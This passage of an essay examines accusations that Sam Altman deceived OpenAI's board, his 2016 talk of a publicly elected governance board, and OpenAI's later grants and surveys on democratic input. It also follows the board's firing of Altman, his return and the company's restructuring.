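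Altman's defence is partly an admission and partly that he doesn't remember. People on a call after the dismissal said that when the directors pressed him to acknowledge a pattern of deception, he answered, "I can't change my personality." He doesn't recall saying it but doesn't deny it. He also argues that some of his apparent inconsistency comes from changing his views as circumstances change, which Farrow thought was not totally unfair. Pixel Envy's *The New Yorker Profiles Sam Altman* remarks that he can't seem to remember much when someone confronts him with an accusation. Some forgetting is natural, as several of these conversations were years old, but it leaves the other person's version as the only one on the record.

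Later that month, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. Altman complained of an "incendiary article" in a blog post about the attack, and Fortune wrote that he was probably referring to the article in *The New Yorker*.

Altman also has defenders who see nothing to excuse. In 2023 the investor Keith Rabois told *The Washington Post* that Altman divided opinion because he was young, successful and ambitious, and people envied him. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to quit unless he came back. Envy may account for some of the hostility in Silicon Valley, but it is a poor explanation for the criticism from Geoffrey Irving, a researcher who had worked for Altman for two years and wrote publicly that week that Altman had always been nice to him and had lied to him on various occasions.

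Most of the commentary on the 2026 investigation was favourable. Pixel Envy called it "carefully adjudicated", and there is some evidence for that. The reporters spent months investigating lurid rumours about Altman's private life, which his rivals were spreading, and reported finding nothing to support them. The blurb for the Lawfare podcast episode *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026) promised listeners "a cohesive narrative with receipts", but a blurb for an interview with the reporters was likely to be favourable.

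Mowshowitz is a more useful judge because he agreed with the article's conclusion and so had little reason to invent faults in how it got there. He already believed that Altman couldn't be trusted, and said that everyone knew the answer to the headline's question. He found the article mostly fair and consistent with his own earlier reporting on the dismissal. But he also thought that it belonged to the "make it look suspicious" school of journalism, that some material could have been cut, and that the framing was at times more of a "gotcha" than he would have liked.

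One exchange shows how a good quotation can mislead. The reporters asked to interview OpenAI researchers working on "existential safety", meaning preventing AI from wiping out humanity. A company representative asked what they meant and said, "That's not, like, a thing." Mowshowitz didn't blame the reporters for using the line. He had some sympathy for the representative, because the term isn't standard, but he thought anyone at OpenAI should have understood it. An OpenAI researcher who posts as "roon" replied that the company's alignment team, which works on keeping AI systems under control, still existed and was one of its largest research programmes.

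Other critics were less interested in who lied to whom. The day after the investigation came out, Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) complained that many of Altman's statements about the future sounded more like "hustles" or "pitches" than serious thought. That is a fair description of some of his blog posts, and readers of a sales pitch know roughly what they are getting, but a charity's directors are entitled to expect something better when they ask their chief executive about a safety review.

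In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, the AI critic Gary Marcus used the investigation to argue for outside review of Altman's decisions. He asked whether anyone would want Altman deciding alone to release a model that could enable a massive biological or cyber attack, and said he wouldn't. His argument would hold even if Altman had never misled anyone, because an honest chief executive can also make a terrible decision.

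## The promise of an elected governance board

Almost ten years before Marcus called for outside review, Altman proposed a much bolder check on his own power. In the 2016 profile, he said OpenAI was "planning a way" for "wide swaths of the world" to elect representatives to a new governance board. He said that if he weren't involved, he would be asking, "Why do these fuckers get to decide what happens to me?"

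Later writers often quoted Altman's remark about elections or his remark about an outsider's complaint without the other. On its own, the complaint can sound like an insider enjoying his luck. In May 2024, Marcus's *What should we learn from OpenAI’s mistakes and broken promises?* printed both remarks, joined by the word "Because", which makes the complaint the reason for holding elections. This is the fullest version in the later articles.

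Marcus called the plan a key promise that OpenAI had not kept. But Altman spoke only of "planning a way", which is weaker than a promise, and he gave no date, no list of voters and no powers for the board. He also didn't make clear what the board would govern. Marcus assumed it would govern OpenAI, while The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, described it as a board "for AI". OpenAI could have opened its own board to voters, but it could hardly have set up a world authority by itself.

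Altman's later comments favour Marcus's interpretation. By June 2023, at least, he was talking about OpenAI's own directors. In an interview with Bloomberg that month, quoted by Analytics India Magazine, he said that the board, "over time, needs to be democratised to include all of humanity".

### An outsider's question, reread

In March 2023, Gruber (2023), who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, came across the profile again and read it "with new eyes". He remembered it as mainly about YC, but now the parts about OpenAI struck him. According to the profile, OpenAI's immediate goals included a household robot that could set and clear a table. A longer-term goal was a general AI system that could pass the Turing test by convincing people it was human.

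Gruber thought ChatGPT already passed. The 2016 passage was specific enough to check, but it doesn't count as prescient because it described a goal rather than a forecast. It matters for governance because OpenAI now seemed to be making progress, which made Altman's question about who decides more pressing.

Elizabeth Weil quoted only the complaint in her September 2023 profile for New York Magazine. She paired it with a scene from that spring, when Altman appeared on stage in San Francisco with the Buddhist monk Jack Kornfield. The moderator asked how he planned to give his AI values. Altman first suggested gathering "as much of humanity as we can" to agree on them, then said Kornfield could just write down ten pages of collective values. The audience grew quiet at the first idea and quieter at the second. One listener told him afterwards that the talk had made them more nervous, because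 they didn't want the world making these decisions.

Weil thought that Altman had "softened his game" after seven years and much media training. He told her he had "so much sympathy" for the idea that something like OpenAI was supposed to be a government project. He swore less, but he had already taken the outsiders' side in 2016. The bigger change was that his remedy had gone from an elected board to a global consensus, which nobody was organising, or else a monk. Weil's readers couldn't see this change because she left out the elections.

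The New Atlantis had quoted both remarks that summer and concluded that Altman had been proposing "some version of this for years". In one 2023 version, governments and international institutions would write a document for AI developers to follow. In another, which he described to a US Senate committee, society and governments would create a data set for giving AI human values. The essay also repeats the 2016 detail that Altman had been reading James Madison's notes on the US Constitutional Convention.

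This is good evidence that the elected board was more than a passing thought. But the versions differ over who would be in charge. Under the 2016 plan, ordinary people would elect representatives, whereas by 2023 Altman was mostly talking about governments, institutions and "society".

The essay gives reasons to doubt that any version would work. In its thought experiment, Thomas Newcomen, who built a steam engine in 1712, invites Queen Anne, Louis XIV, Peter the Great and a sample of serfs to decide how people should use it. The guests would not have had an equal say, and they could hardly have foreseen the Industrial Revolution. The essay concludes that half of Altman's project is open and democratic and half is closed and autocratic, and that he can't have both.

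The steam engine is a good joke but a slightly unfair test, because a board can notice that a company is skipping its safety checks without foreseeing three centuries of history. The objection works better against a summit that writes the rules once than against representatives who can keep meeting and change their minds.

Two years later Cooperman quoted the complaint and added that Altman "seldom makes such concessions anymore". That isn't quite fair, since he told Bloomberg in 2023 that people shouldn't trust him, but she had noticed a real change. Altman told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that he used to worry a lot about the concentration of power and now expected AI to make everybody much more powerful. But people who use a powerful chatbot still have no say over the company that makes it.

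### Ten grants and a survey

OpenAI's most serious attempt to involve the public began in May 2023. In *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) it offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in deciding democratically what rules AI systems should follow. Each team had to involve at least 500 people. The announcement mentions electing representatives only in a footnote, as one way to reach a decision alongside majority votes and randomly chosen juries.

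The suggested questions were about how chatbots and image generators should behave, such as whether an assistant should give medical advice or what sort of person a model should draw when asked for "a CEO". Teams could propose their own questions, but the programme covered only the behaviour of models, not who should run OpenAI. The results were not binding, "at least for now". OpenAI warned of "participation washing", roughly, inviting people to take part so that a decision looks democratic when it isn't.

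Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied for the grants. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) describes what the ten winning teams learned. One team produced guidelines that more than 72% of Democrats, independents and Republicans supported, even on vaccine information. Other findings were less encouraging for the idea of a world election. Opinions could change from day to day, people recruited online tended to be more optimistic about AI, and speech recognition tools struggled with Tagalog and other Filipino languages. VentureBeat asked in a headline whether the project was more than PR.

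The teams built working prototypes and published their code, so in that sense the effort was more than PR. But it was also moving away from representatives. In *Inside OpenAI's Plan to Make AI More 'Democratic'*, Perrigo recalls Altman telling *TIME* in November 2023 that AI made "mass-scale direct democracy" possible. "AI can just chat with everybody and get their actual preferences," he said.

Asking people for their preferences through a chatbot might be an excellent way to find out what they want, but they have to hope that the company acts on their answers. An elected director can demand to see documents, vote against the chief executive and explain to the public why.

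The research led to an exercise that OpenAI described in *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked answers to difficult prompts. OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and found that the two agreed about 80% of the time. The actual agreement may be lower, because an AI model judged which answers the Spec favoured, and OpenAI acknowledged that the model's earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced its interpretation.

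OpenAI adopted some of the changes based on the disagreements, postponed others and rejected the rest. The participants therefore had some influence, which is more than most companies offer. But OpenAI selected the prompts, chose the changes through internal review, and did not check the final proposals with the participants whose answers led to them.

### The board that could fire him

None of this changed how OpenAI chose its directors. According to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say over Sam Altman sacking*, the charter required them to represent the interests of "humanity". In November 2023 the board had six members, none of them elected by the public: three of OpenAI's co-founders, including Altman, and three independent members.

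Altman nevertheless cited the board as a reason to feel safe. Sullivan's *Sam Altman: You should not trust Sam Altman* collects his answers from the June 2023 Bloomberg interview. Asked whether the world should trust him, Altman said no and added, "The board can fire me. I think that's important."

Five months later the board fired Altman, and within days he was back. "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad," the philosopher Toby Ord told Guest and Meaker (2023), in *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*. Altman took the opposite view at Davos in January, saying that "the board did have all of the power there" and that he only thought about returning after some directors called him the morning after his firing (Fortune, 2024).

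The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't keep him out once nearly all the staff had threatened to leave. An elected board might have done better, since directors with millions of voters behind them would have found it easier to hold out. But the staff might have gone to Microsoft anyway, leaving the elected directors in charge of a company with few employees.

The new directors were Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce; the economist Larry Summers; and Adam D'Angelo, a member of the old board. Corporate board specialists told Fortune (2023) that they were not entirely convinced. When Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, Axios' *AI's destiny* (2024) warned that efforts to "strengthen governance" could remove what was left of OpenAI's nonprofit character.

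That May, OpenAI announced a new safety committee. In *Sam Altman, then and now*, Marcus put the announcement under the 2016 quotation and asked what had happened to the plan to let "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a governance board. The question was fair, though a company can need a safety committee whether or not it has an elected board.

The dispute over ownership mattered more. In an open letter reported by Al-Sibai, signatories including Marcus and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called themselves the legal beneficiaries of OpenAI's charitable mission. They complained that OpenAI was "sitting on both sides of the table in a closed boardroom" while making a deal on humanity's behalf.

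In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a more conventional for-profit company. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the company and appoints its directors, which gives it more influence than an ordinary shareholder with the same stake. But Mowshowitz quotes the 2026 investigation as reporting that all but one of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. The foundation's directors therefore largely supervise themselves, and the public elects none of them.

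### A hard plan or an easy thing to say

Altman wrote about democracy again in April 2026, in his blog post after the attack on his house. "It is important that the democratic process remains more powerful than companies," he wrote. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* agreed with the sentence but contrasted it with OpenAI's lobbying. The company had opposed a California bill on safety standards, pressed the European Union to weaken its AI Act, and supported an Illinois bill that would have limited its liability for serious harm.

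The columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic and concedes that lobbying is, to some extent, working within the democratic process. Altman can reasonably prefer existing legislatures to a new world electorate, since they already have voters, courts and the power to fine people. But the lobbying makes his position harder to accept, because a company that relies on legislatures to keep it in check has less excuse for trying to weaken the rules they write.

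The charitable explanation for the missing board is that Altman meant what he said but found it too hard to do. He returned to the idea for years, and OpenAI funded related research. The grant teams ran into problems with language, recruitment and changing opinions, even though they were only trying to agree on how a chatbot should behave.

Difficulty is a weaker excuse for the early years. In 2016 OpenAI had about fifty staff and no investors expecting a return, so it could have experimented with an elected seat fairly easily. Few people might have voted, because hardly anyone outside the industry knew what OpenAI was. After it created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and raised a billion dollars from Microsoft, giving strangers power over the company would have been much harder.

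The less charitable explanation is that the plan offered reassurance without binding OpenAI to anything. It had no deadline, and none of the later versions took a final decision away from OpenAI. The intended audience may have included recruits as well as the public. Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI's claim to be the good guys was a key selling point with its early recruits, some of whom took large pay cuts. Talk of elections would have suited that pitch whether or not anyone intended to hold them.

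Altman once gave other people the power to remove him, on a much smaller scale. According to the 2026 investigation, when he became chief executive he agreed to resign if Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever both thought it necessary. All three men confirmed the pact, although Altman disputed how the reporters characterised it and Brockman called it informal and altruistic. The pact suggests that Altman was serious about being removable, but it was a private agreement with two colleagues, and the board was alarmed when it found out.

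Another episode in the investigation suggests a less democratic attitude to the rest of the world. OpenAI executives discussed what staff called the "countries plan". OpenAI's policy director at the time described it as making nations feel they had to fund the company because refusing would be dangerous. Brockman says he wasn't serious, and OpenAI dropped the idea after several employees talked about quitting. The idea was apparently Brockman's, so it is weak evidence of whether Altman wanted elections.

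Documents from 2016 and 2017 would be better evidence of what Altman wanted. Draft voting rules, legal advice or even an email asking who would get a vote would show that someone was working on the plan. If OpenAI's staff first heard of it from the magazine, that would suggest it was mostly talk. OpenAI has published some of the founders' emails in response to Musk's lawsuit, so more may come out.

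OpenAI could also provide new evidence by letting outsiders make a decision that it has to follow even when it disagrees. The foundation could reserve one board seat for a director elected by the public, with full access to safety reports and a vote on whether to keep the chief executive. That would be far less than Altman described in 2016, but OpenAI would give up some control, which it hasn't done through any of its surveys or grants.
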